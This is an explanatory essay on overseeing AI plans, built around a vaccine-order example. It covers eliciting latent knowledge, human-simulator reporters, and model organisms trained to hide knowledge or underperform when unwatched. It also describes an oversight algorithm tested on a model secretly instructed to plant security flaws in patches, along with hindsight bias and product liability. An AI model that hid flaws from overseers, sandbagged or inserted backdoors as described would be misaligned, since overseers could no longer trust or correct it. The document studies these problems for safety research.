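Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why even an overseer smarter than the AI can misjudge the AI's actions. The AI has reason to do its best only if it can't see any way in which the overseer's reward for an action differs from the action's real value to the overseer. But the AI may have had thoughts while choosing the action that the overseer never had. Suppose the AI solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands in only some of the digits. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution, and so can't tell whether the AI's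 digits are part of a complete solution.

The AI can settle that case by showing the rest of its solution. If the overseer instead wants a cat picture with no secret message in it, the AI could prove that a picture is bad by revealing a message, but it has no short proof that a picture is good. A commenter on Arbital draws this contrast and asks how an overseer can elicit the arguments *against* an action. The vaccine order raises the same difficulty, because the supplier's test data would prove that the flaw exists, but no document could prove that the AI knows of no flaw. The commenter also mentions that rewarding the AI for useful information about its own plan gives it a reason to choose plans with a lot to reveal.

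While questioning Christiano about informed oversight, the researcher Wei Dai asked why the overseer can't just give a low rating to any action whose rationale it doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well even though it is very hard to find out why. An AI that never took such actions would be less useful than AI systems that did, so people would use those instead.

### The SmartVault and its two reporters

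The best-known attempt to find out what an AI knows is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A search procedure then looks for actions that lead to footage people like, such as a diamond on its pedestal.

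Some of those actions will protect the diamond. Others will replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage will look just as good. But to predict the footage correctly after tampering, the model must somehow have taken the tampering into account. That information is latent knowledge, meaning that the model uses it but it doesn't appear in the output people see.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, called the reporter, to the model. The reporter answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in situations they can't follow.

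The training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* takes what the model has worked out and puts it into human terms. If the model represents what is at every point in space, for example, the translator checks which points contain the diamond. A *human simulator* instead works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted footage, and gives that as its answer. Applied to the vaccine plan, the two would answer like this:

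| Question | What the AI has worked out | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will these visibly spoiled doses work? (training) | They will not | No | No |
| Will these normal-looking doses work in winter? | They will not | No | Yes |
| How likely is strain A to spread? | 70% | 70% | Whatever the overseer believes |

Both reporters get every training question right, so the developers can't tell from the scores which one they have. If the people labelling the training data make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

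Christiano and colleagues looked for signs that would reveal a human simulator. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera. An action that looks harmless raises the chance of tampering to 49%, which the model has learned but people haven't. After that action, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person would attribute each safe-looking video to either a successful defence or tampering, with equal probability, so a human simulator's answers put each at about 25% and almost never report both together. A direct translator's answers put tampering at 49% and a successful defence at 1%, and treat them as independent.

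Developers could penalise a reporter for that odd pattern, in which one explanation seems to rule out the other. But a reporter could learn to adjust its answers to remove the pattern without translating anything. Christiano and colleagues describe how such a reporter might work and reject this penalty as a complete solution.

### Gambles with known odds

Even with a perfect translator, the argument from what the AI knows has gaps. An AI can't aim at strain B, but it can knowingly accept a 30% risk of it. Suppose its developers reward it for saving money, and one order costs less than two. The AI may choose the single order because its reward doesn't count the harm from a wrong strain. If the overseer thought the risk was 5%, calling the result bad luck would be too generous to the AI.

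Repetition widens the gap. If an AI makes ten independent gambles, each with a 30% chance of failure, the probability that at least one will fail is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The AI cannot tell which one will fail, but it can be nearly certain that at least one of its plans will do harm.

The AI already has these odds when it proposes the plan, so the argument still holds if "what the AI knows" includes its probabilities. But the overseer needs to ask for them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the value that the AI considers most probable. By that definition, an AI that gives strain B a 30% chance is honest when it says that strain A will spread. An overseer deciding whether to buy a second vaccine needs to know the 30%. A trusted predictor could supply that figure even if the AI did not report it.

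### Rules that wait for an event

A plan can also contain a rule that takes effect only if a certain event happens. Suppose the vaccine contract lets the supplier sell the doses abroad if their price doubles before October. If the price doubles and the doses leave the country in September, nobody could have known in February that the price would rise, but the overseer could have seen from the contract what would follow if it did.

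Even if the AI doesn't know whether the price will double, it can still want the doses sold if that happens. An overseer should therefore list the rule and the event as separate facts, like the vaccine's decay and the power cut, and ask what would happen under the plan in each case that matters.

A rule that exists only in how the AI itself would behave is harder to find. Christiano distinguishes between looking inside an AI to learn what it knows, so as to judge its action, and looking inside to find out under what conditions it would act differently. An honest answer to "What do you know about this plan?" may not reveal those conditions, because an AI may be disposed to do something later without representing that fact now. Similarly, few people could reliably say what they would do in a fire. An overseer can discover some of these dispositions by running a frozen copy of the AI on invented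 scenarios, as they might with a predictor.

### Harm that training selects without anyone knowing

Dai's deeper objection was that training can steer a plan towards harm, while the argument assumes that only the AI can. Training reinforces whatever earns a high reward, including any line of thought that happens to trigger an error in the overseer's ratings. It does this even if the thought is about an unrelated topic and the AI has no notion of deceiving anyone. In that case, an overseer who could read all of the AI's knowledge would find no plan to deceive.

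Suppose an AI in training tries 1,000 ways of buying vaccine, and the overseer rates each with a potency test on delivery. In ten of them, the vaccine contains an additive that, unknown to anyone, makes the test read too high. All ten get top marks, and so do 90 sound purchases. If training keeps only the purchases with top marks, the share with the additive rises from 1% to 10%, even though nobody was looking for a way to fool the test.

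Something similar can happen to people without any AI. In Dai's example, someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries various defences. One of them happens to make the detector wrongly report no attacks, and the person keeps using that defence because it seems to work.

Another researcher replied to Dai that training changes a model gradually, so an overseer could inspect successive versions, find the last one it could judge, and retrain from there. Dai answered that training may use far more computing power than the model it produces, so training could eventually find every weakness in the overseer. He also doubted that future training methods would have to be gradual. Christiano has accepted in principle the related point that a model working with something as simple as pencil and paper could end up disempowering people without representing that fact anywhere inside it.

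Dai's objection seriously weakens the argument, since an overseer could know everything the AI knows and still approve the additive. But it doesn't show that unresolved future facts are any more dangerous. Whether the additive distorts the test is already settled in February, and a better potency test would reveal it. Training can favour a plan only because of results that have already come in, so neither training nor the AI can favour one because of a mutation that hasn't happened yet. The argument should therefore conclude only that neither can aim for a failure that depends on unresolved future facts. A failure that neither aimed for can also depend on present facts that nobody has checked.

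### Noise or a clever plan

An AI may also know something that the overseer has no way to ask about. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood the situation. In one of their examples, people who believe that bad air causes flu oversee an AI that knows about viruses. Narrow elicitation does not require the AI to explain viruses to them.

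Another example shows what this leaves out. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because, unknown to her, tiny machines in his brain made him say it. Alice never expected any explanation except chance, so Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the reporter's answer. If she asks him for the capital of France and he says Paris, she does expect an explanation, that he learned it, and this would be plainly false if a machine had produced the answer.

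They acknowledge that narrow elicitation therefore has a limit. It can reveal that the people on a camera feed are dead and that the footage is fake, but it cannot separate noise in the environment from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand". They still think narrow elicitation may be enough for deploying powerful AI safely, because people who remain safe can work out harder questions later.

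Suppose the vaccine doses decay through a chemical process the overseer has no concept of. An honest reporter can still say that the order will probably fail, because the overseer knows what failure means. But if the overseer asks why, "by chance" would be an acceptable answer. The overseer would get the same answer about the strain, where the cause really is chance.

### Comparing plans that looked equally good

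Christiano and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on clever plans of this kind being rare, since one arises only when somebody carefully selects it. The overseer does not need to understand the plan.

In one thought experiment, a person watches a ten-second advert chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the person sincerely decides to devote their life to making paperclips. A review of those five years reveals no manipulation, because nothing in them looks wrong. But the person could have watched any of many adverts, and beforehand they had no strong preference among them. In nearly all of those possible futures, they think a world full of paperclips would be bad. The one future in which they approve of it is an outlier, which is reason enough to distrust their approval.

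An overseer could treat the vaccine order in the same way. Suppose 20 possible orders look equally good in February. They all target strain A and have similar prices and delivery dates. The AI chooses one whose vaccine has a 50% chance of losing its potency, compared with 2% for each of the others. The overseer asks an honest reporter how likely each order is to fail:

| | Wrong strain | Potency lost | Order fails for either reason |
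|---|---|---|---|
| The order the AI chose | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| Each of the other 19 orders | 30% | 2% | 31.4% |
| Average of all 20 | 30% | 4.4% | 33.1% |

The overseer needs only the last column. The risk from strain B is the same for every order, so it can't explain why one order is twice as likely to fail as the rest. Something is wrong with that order, whether or not the AI intended it, and the overseer can tell without knowing any chemistry. The overseer could also have picked one of the 20 orders at random, which would have lowered the chance of failure to 33.1%.

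*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* starts from the same observation that if an overseer rates many strategies as good and some are actually bad, the AI may choose a bad one. It proposes adding an objective that rewards entropy, a measure of unpredictability.

The comparison can mislead. If all 20 suppliers use the same faulty stopper in their vials, every order is equally likely to fail and none stands out, so the overseer would mistake the flaw for bad luck. If the AI draws up the list of alternatives, it could also fill the list with poor orders that make its own choice look ordinary.

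Sometimes the sound plan is the outlier. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who can breathe many kinds of air without noticing any immediate problem, but who slowly lose their judgement in all but the normal one. Comparing the possible atmospheres would make sanity look like the anomaly. Similarly, suppose only one of the 20 orders keeps the vaccine refrigerated, and the overseer wrongly believes that the new room-temperature storage works just as well. The other 19 would probably fail, and the overseer might conclude that this much failure is normal for a flu vaccine.

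Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the average as a presumption that a good argument can overturn. One such argument is that a situation closely resembles the conditions people are adapted to. They reject the simpler rule of trusting whatever would have happened by default, because someone else's manipulation may have shaped it. For the vaccine, decades of experience with refrigeration would be a good reason to trust the one refrigerated order.

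The method also requires the AI to predict the outcomes of plans that nobody will carry out. This is fairly natural for an AI that compares many actions before choosing one. It is much harder when the danger comes from an outside attacker, because the AI would have to work out what else the attacker could have done. Christiano and colleagues call the idea their current best guess and say that formalizing it brings many complications.

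### Research on elicitation in 2025 and 2026

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least understand why it is so difficult. Researchers have since made more progress on explaining the difficulty and building tests for the problem than on solving it.

Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem about this difficulty. They consider an AI that judges whether code is correct, trained on examples that a human engineer has labelled without mistakes. The AI could learn to report whether code is correct or to report what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contain no such code. If training does not favour either of two AI systems that perform equally well, it may therefore produce the one that reports what the engineer would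 say, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. If the engineer instead makes mistakes in a learnable pattern, the outcome is worse, because every AI that performs optimally is then an evaluation simulator.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Methods that judge an AI only by its behaviour cannot give certainty, but the result leaves room for methods that look inside the AI or favour honest systems in some other way. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the difficulty that ARC considered central. They offer no solutions.

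They also prove that when an AI is in a position to guess correctly and is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. That condition does not hold for the flu strain, so an honest AI can still name the wrong strain.

There is reasonable evidence that models have information that they leave out of their answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and in which researchers could predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading. It proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality and telling the model how good each one is. Developers could then ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The model would still have to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator used in training, and the theorem gives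 reason for caution about that extrapolation.

Other researchers plant a secret in a model and try to get it out. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Many of the techniques they tried helped an AI auditor guess the secret better than simple baselines did. The most effective ones involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which requires no access to its internal workings.

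Models can also learn to resist attempts to elicit what they know. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform when they think the overseer does not know the answer, and to cooperate otherwise. They argue that a useful test model must be selective in this way, withstand elicitation, and keep the knowledge it is hiding. Their strongest model withstands elicitation substantially better than earlier ones while still meeting the other two conditions. Researchers trained these models to behave this way, so we can infer little from them about how often ordinary training produces such behaviour.

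How much a search for hidden knowledge should reassure an overseer depends on how well the method works against the AI in question. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is hiding a flaw in the vaccine plan. If its method would uncover 80% of hidden flaws and never raises a false alarm, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2%.

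If the AI resists so well that the method would uncover only 20% of hidden flaws, the same result lowers the probability only to 8.2%. Researchers can measure the method's success rate on secrets they planted themselves, but the overseer has to guess the rate for a secret nobody planted.

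## Deciding on a plan and judging the decision afterwards

An overseer that has the best forecast it can get, and has searched for flaws the AI might be hiding, still has to decide what to do. It can approve the vaccine order, reject it, wait for more evidence, split the order between the two strains, or approve it in stages that it can stop or reverse. Whichever it chooses, it won't know in February which strain will spread, but the choice greatly affects how much it loses if the favoured strain turns out to be the wrong one.

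### What waiting is worth

Suppose strain A has an 80% chance of spreading, as in the earlier example of the best possible forecaster. A full order for the right strain is worth 100, in whatever unit the government uses, and a full order for the wrong strain is worth -100. Splitting the order is worth 30 whichever strain spreads, and rejecting the order is worth 0. Waiting a month subtracts 20 because the vaccine arrives late, but raises the chance of picking the right strain from 80% to 95%.

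Committing to strain A now is worth, on average,

0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 100 = 60.

Waiting is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 − 20 = 70.

Waiting helps only because the overseer might change its mind. Since a good forecaster's revisions average out to zero, the later forecasts for strain A must average 80%. The forecast therefore has a five in six chance of rising to 95% and a one in six chance of falling to 5%. If it rises, the overseer places the order it would have placed anyway, but if it falls, the overseer avoids an order with a 95% chance of failing. An overseer that would buy vaccine for strain A whatever it learned should not wait, because it would lose 20 without any benefit.

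The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher brought this idea into environmental policy in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a wilderness area that nobody could restore once it was developed. If people may later learn how valuable the wilderness is, preserving it for now has an extra value that a decision-maker who ignores future learning will miss. This is true even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk, because preserving the land leaves open the choice to develop it later.

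Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD says it requires uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and an opportunity to learn more. In the vaccine example this value is 30, because waiting is worth 70 if the overseer uses what it learns but only 40 if it orders vaccine for strain A regardless.

A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting, because it leaves out what is lost by delaying. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value from a measure named after the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which is the *net* value of waiting when one can learn. Here the net value is 70 − 60, or 10.

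### When the wrong strain costs ten times as much

Now suppose everything else stays the same, but a full order for the wrong strain costs 1,000, perhaps because hospitals relied on the vaccine and made no other preparations.

| Decision | Value if the wrong strain costs 100 | Value if the wrong strain costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the order | 0 | 0 |
| Commit to strain A now | 60 | −120 |
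| Split the order | 30 | 30 |
| Wait a month, then commit | 70 | 25 |

Committing now has fallen from second place to last, below buying no vaccine. Its 20% chance of the wrong strain used to take 20 off its value and now takes off 200. Waiting leaves a 5% chance of the wrong strain, so its deduction rises from 5 to 50. The split order contains vaccine for both strains, so its value stays the same.

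With these probabilities, committing now is best if the loss from choosing the wrong strain is less than about 33, waiting is best between 33 and 900, and splitting is best above 900. The forecast is the same in all three cases, so an overseer that knows only that strain A has an 80% chance cannot tell which decision is right.

The information is also worth less in the second case, even though much more is at stake. Before counting the delay, waiting raises the value of the overseer's best decision from 60 to 90 in the first case, but only from 30 to 45 in the second. The overseer already has a safe alternative in the split order, so new evidence can add only 15, which is less than the 20 lost to the delay.

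The second result, however, would reverse if waiting raised the chance of picking the right strain to 96% instead of 95%. Waiting would then be worth 36, more than splitting. No record of flu forecasts is long enough to distinguish 95% from 96%. When a mistake would be very damaging, an overseer has good reason to prefer a decision that doesn't depend on such small differences, even if another has a slightly higher expected value.

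### When an overseer cannot wait or turn back

Waiting helps only if useful evidence arrives before the deadline. Production and distribution take at least six months, so a government that waited until June would get its doses in December at the earliest. Waiting until April 2025 would have delayed the vaccine without revealing subclade K, which nobody recorded until that June.

In an emergency, waiting may amount to rejecting the plan. If an AI proposes disconnecting a hospital's network during an attack, the attacker can do permanent damage while the overseer gathers evidence. The asymmetry that Arrow and Fisher described then disappears or reverses, because the overseer can reconnect the network later but can't recover stolen records.

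An overseer can sometimes pay for the option to change the plan later. For example, the supplier might agree to let the government switch strains after a month without delaying delivery, so the government could commit now and still use the new evidence. If this clause costs 10, the plan is worth 80 when the wrong strain means a loss of 100, and 35 when it means a loss of 1,000, which makes it the best option in both cases. The overseer should check that the clause will work in practice, because a right to switch is worthless if the factory has already used all its capacity on strain A.

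Approving a plan in stages works the same way, but it protects only against failures that show up early. The supplier could store 1,000 doses for two months before the government pays for the rest. This might well reveal the potency problem, but no trial in the spring would reveal the winter strain. Stages also offer little protection if the first one cannot be undone, as when an AI publishes dangerous information or releases a modified organism.

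### An algorithm that adjusts its own caution

An overseer that judges many plans can become stricter or more lenient as the results come in. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, turns this into an algorithm called Calibrated Collective Oversight. An AI agent proposes several actions and gives each a score *U*(*a*) for how useful it seems. One option is always a cautious default, *a*₀, such as doing nothing. A panel of *n* overseers, which can be weaker than the agent, then scores each option as well. The algorithm adds up how far the panel's scores for an action differ from its scores for the default:

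Δ(*a*) = |*q*₁(*a*) − *q*₁(*a*₀)| + … + |*q*ₙ(*a*) − *q*ₙ(*a*₀)|.

The agent then carries out the action with the highest value of *U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*), where λ is the level of caution. If λ is 0, the panel has no influence. If λ is high enough, the agent always takes the default.

After each action, someone measures the harm, ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the algorithm updates its caution:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α).

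Here α is the rate of harm the users are willing to accept, and η controls the size of each adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen good outcomes cancel one bad one, so λ stays level only when one outcome in twenty is bad.

This leads to a guarantee with a short proof. Let λ̄ be the level of caution at which the agent always takes the default, and assume that the default never does harm. Above λ̄ there is no harm, so λ can only fall, and it can never climb higher than λ̄ + η. Adding up the updates over *T* decisions shows that λ has changed in total by η × (total harm − α*T*). If λ started at λ₀, no higher than λ̄ + η, the total harm is therefore at most

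α*T* + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1.

For example, suppose λ has to rise by 0.9 to reach λ̄. With the same α and η, 300 decisions can lead to at most 15 + 4 = 19 bad outcomes, or 6.3%. The 4 doesn't grow with the number of decisions, so it adds less to the percentage as more decisions are made. If people learn about each outcome up to *D* decisions late, the limit on the number of bad outcomes rises by *D*.

The guarantee covers any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary, and the algorithm doesn't need to forecast anything. This makes the algorithm attractive when failures depend on facts that aren't settled yet. But people have to be able to measure the harm, and they need a default action that is safe. The panel must also score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, because no amount of caution would rule out an action with the same score.

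The researchers tested the algorithm on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, with different amounts of effort. With 50% probability, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. The panel was ten separate runs of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each run saw the proposed patch and four random files from the project, and looked for anything suspicious. The least thorough patch never had a planted flaw and served as the default.

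| How the patch was chosen | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Algorithm with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Algorithm with a 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Algorithm with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The algorithm came close to its targets, but the panel contributed rather little. If someone had ignored the panel, picked the most thorough patch for a random one in eleven problems and used the default for the rest, an average of 5% of the chosen patches would have had a planted flaw and about 13.5% of the problems would have been solved. The algorithm with a 5% target solved 14.3%, only two or three more problems out of 300. Unlike the algorithm, though, the random rule requires knowing the 55% figure in advance. The algorithm's main strength seems to be that it finds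 the right level of caution even when the panel is poor at telling good patches from bad ones. The rates still tracked the targets when the panel had a single member.

In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventure games in which a player can get ahead by lying or stealing. In one game, the unconstrained agent had an avoidable-violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. A 10% target lowered these to 10.9% and 49.0, and a 5% target lowered them to 6.2% and 39.5. Both violation rates exceeded their targets, which the researchers attribute to the short run of 100 steps, because a short run gives the fixed part of the bound more weight.

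For the flu strain, no panel could give different scores in an A winter and a B winter. The algorithm could reduce wrong orders only by choosing the default, such as a split order, more often. It would also learn slowly, because it would get only one result a year. With the numbers above, the guarantee would allow up to five failures in the first 20 years, rather than the one implied by a 5% target.

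### Why a low failure rate does not prevent a catastrophe

Limiting the average rate of bad outcomes doesn't limit how bad any one of them can be. A 1% target over 1,000 plans permits ten failures, plus the fixed allowance. If one of those failures causes irreparable harm, the 990 successes don't make up for it, and the algorithm becomes more cautious only afterwards.

The scale from 0 to 1 adds to the problem. If the loss of a country's whole vaccine supply counts as 1, the loss of one clinic's doses might count as 0.001, and the algorithm would hardly react to small failures that could have been warnings. If both count as 1, it would treat a national disaster like a routine mistake.

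Setting the target to zero doesn't fix this. The level of caution would then never fall, but the guarantee would still allow (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 bad outcomes. To rule them all out, the algorithm would have to start so cautious that the agent always took the default. *Calibrating Conservatism* acknowledges that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommends also monitoring the risk from each action.

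An overseer who monitors each action would have to keep the average plan's chance of catastrophe to 0.001% to hold the total chance below about 1% over 1,000 plans. No predictor has a track record that could confirm a probability that small. When a plan with a bearable worst outcome is available, as with the split order, choosing it is safer than relying on an estimate of the risk.

### Reviewing a plan that failed

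Suppose the overseer approved the single order for strain A and strain B spread. A review has to work out whether the overseer decided badly or was unlucky. It can do so in four steps:

1. Reconstruct what the overseer could have known in February, using dated records.
2. Compare its forecast with the best forecast available from that evidence.
3. Establish what the AI knew, with the elicitation methods described in the previous section.
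4. Look at the decision together with many others, including some that turned out well.

Dated records matter because people who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. Students who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons, students told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students told nothing, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Most of the reported outcomes were false, so the students weren't simply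 recalling history.

Asking people to ignore the result barely helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high on average. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat his work and two failures. The successful attempt had 890 participants and repeated the experiment closest to a reviewer's task, in which people tried to ignore the result. The effect may be less dependable than its fame suggests, but an overseer can guard against it with little effort by writing down its forecast and reasons before the outcome is known.

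Knowing the result also changes which facts seem important. Students who heard of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some early defeats. Similarly, the viruses of group J.2.4 now look like an obvious warning of subclade K. A reviewer should list the other small groups of flu viruses on record in February 2025 and count how many went on to spread. If almost none did, the warning was weak.

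For the second step, the reviewer can give February's evidence to forecasters who don't know the result. An AI forecaster is suitable only if its training data end before the winter and it cannot search the web. If the forecasters also give strain B about a 20% chance, the overseer's forecast was probably reasonable. If they give it 50%, the overseer may have missed something in the evidence.

A reviewer who gets the probabilities right can still blame an overseer for bad luck. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although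 the physician knew the same things in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 participants, which supported this effect.

Baron and Hershey do not conclude that reviewers should always ignore outcomes. An outcome is fair evidence about a decision-maker whose information is hidden, especially one with a motive to misreport it. If the overseer fully recorded its evidence and reasoning, the reviewer learns nothing more about its decision from the arrival of strain B. But the AI may have known something it left out, so a failure should raise the reviewer's suspicion of the AI, and a loss of potency should raise it far more than the wrong strain.

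Baron and Hershey also remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. A review of failures alone will miss an overseer that never asked for the storage data but was lucky with the supplier. Reviewing a random sample of successful plans would catch some of these mistakes before they cause damage.

### Twenty approvals at a stated risk of 5%

A series of plans tests the stated risks better than a single failure does. Suppose an overseer approves 20 independent plans, each with a stated 5% risk of failure. On average, one will fail. If the stated risk is correct, the chance of exactly *k* failures is

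C(20, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(20−*k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* plans out of 20.

| Failures | Chance of at least this many if the risk is 5% | Chance of at least this many if the risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.2% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 26.4% | 82.4% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 35.2% |

Three failures should prompt a closer look, and four would be hard to explain by luck. But the test often misses an understated risk. If the true risk is 15%, three times the stated figure, there is a 65% chance of fewer than four failures. The test is much more reliable with 100 plans. The chance of ten or more failures is then 2.8% if the risk is 5%, and about 94% if it is 15%.

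The calculation assumes that the plans fail independently. If all 20 were vaccine orders for the same strain in different regions, one mutation could ruin them all, and 20 failures would be no more surprising than one. A reviewer should count those orders as a single bet.

The reviewer should also choose the threshold before looking at the results. If 30 departments each approve 20 plans at a true risk of 5%, the chance that at least one department will have four or more failures by luck alone is 38%. When the stated risks differ between plans, the reviewer can add them up to get the expected number of failures and compare that with the actual number.

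If plans fail more often than predicted, the stated risks were too low, but the failure rate alone doesn't show why. The predictor may lack skill, the AI may be hiding flaws, or the world may have changed since anyone last checked the predictor. Sorting the failures by cause can help distinguish these explanations. If most of them involve facts that the AI had access to, it is more likely that the AI was hiding flaws.

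### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Some failures come from a false belief that every expert had good reason to hold. The sociologist John Downer calls these epistemic accidents in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). He contrasts them with what Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several trivial faults happen to combine in a complicated system. A normal accident is unlikely to happen twice in the same way, and engineers learn little from it, whereas an epistemic accident will probably happen again until somebody corrects the belief. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative technology, where engineers have less experience.

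His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of a Boeing 737's fuselage tore off at 24,000 feet above Hawaii, and a flight attendant was swept out. The designers had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels, with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading. They expected any rupture to open a flap, release the pressure safely and be obvious. Instead, many tiny cracks beside neighbouring rivets joined into one long crack, which the straps could not contain.

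Boeing had tested for this by pressurizing half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the planned life of the aircraft, and found no major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, well glued and dry. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, its panels were badly glued, and it flew in warm, salty air that corroded the metal. Downer argues that engineers can never test every combination of conditions, so they have to judge which ones matter, and some reasonable judgements will be wrong.

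The official findings make this accident look much more avoidable. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gave the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage. *Boeing 737-200*, a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a long series of warnings. Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and Boeing stopped making them that way in 1972. In 1987 Boeing recommended inspecting joints all along the fuselage, but the FAA made inspections compulsory for only some of them, and the joint that later failed was not included. The required method could have detected cracks in a joint that the airline did have to inspect. Boeing had also told the airline that its most heavily used 737s were in poor condition, but had not told the FAA.

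Hindsight bias could also affect this list, since investigators drew it up after the accident. One passenger, for instance, reported only afterwards that she had seen a crack as she boarded. But the bulletins, the 1987 order and Boeing's evaluation all existed before the accident, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. The FAA adds that many people in the industry knew about the corrosion and cracking but did not fully understand the implications.

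Whether a stronger overseer would have known about the danger depends on which decision it was making. An overseer deciding in April 1988 whether this aircraft should fly could have found the danger by inspecting the aircraft. An overseer approving the design in the 1960s would have had a far harder task, and Downer's account is more convincing there. Even so, the chemistry and mechanics that determine how badly glued joints age in salty air were already fixed, and a stronger overseer might have thought to test an old, corroded fuselage. Epistemic accidents of this kind therefore show how hard it can be to find a present fact, and are not examples of failures that depend on unresolved future facts.

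Downer says that his argument does not depend on Aloha, which he uses only as an illustration. He accepts that most accidents may be avoidable and that people could use the idea of an epistemic accident to escape blame, but he offers no simple rule for telling a blameless accident from a careless one. A reviewer can at least ask anyone who offers this excuse to name the false belief, show the evidence that supported it at the time, and say which available tests might have exposed it.

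### A legal defence for defects nobody could discover

Courts face a similar problem when a product injures someone because of a defect that the manufacturer could not have found. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products, including software, that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

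The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Because the standard is objective, the company cannot defend itself by showing that it lacked the skill or never looked. This resembles asking whether the best possible overseer could have detected a plan's failure, although the legal standard refers to existing knowledge, not everything a superhuman intelligence might have inferred.

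The relevant time includes the period when the manufacturer still controls the product, and the ability to supply software updates counts as control. An AI developer that can still update its model may therefore have to keep up with new research after release. A separate exemption covers defects that arise only after a product goes on sale, but it does not apply to software or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control.

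The directive also discourages concealment. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume the product was defective if the company does not. If the supplier's test data already showed that the vaccine would lose its potency, the defence should fail.

The flu strain fits this defence less well. A vaccine is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court might well decide that a vaccine for the wrong strain, made exactly as ordered, is not defective. People can claim under the directive only for injury and certain losses of property and data, so a government could not use it to recover the price of a wasted order.

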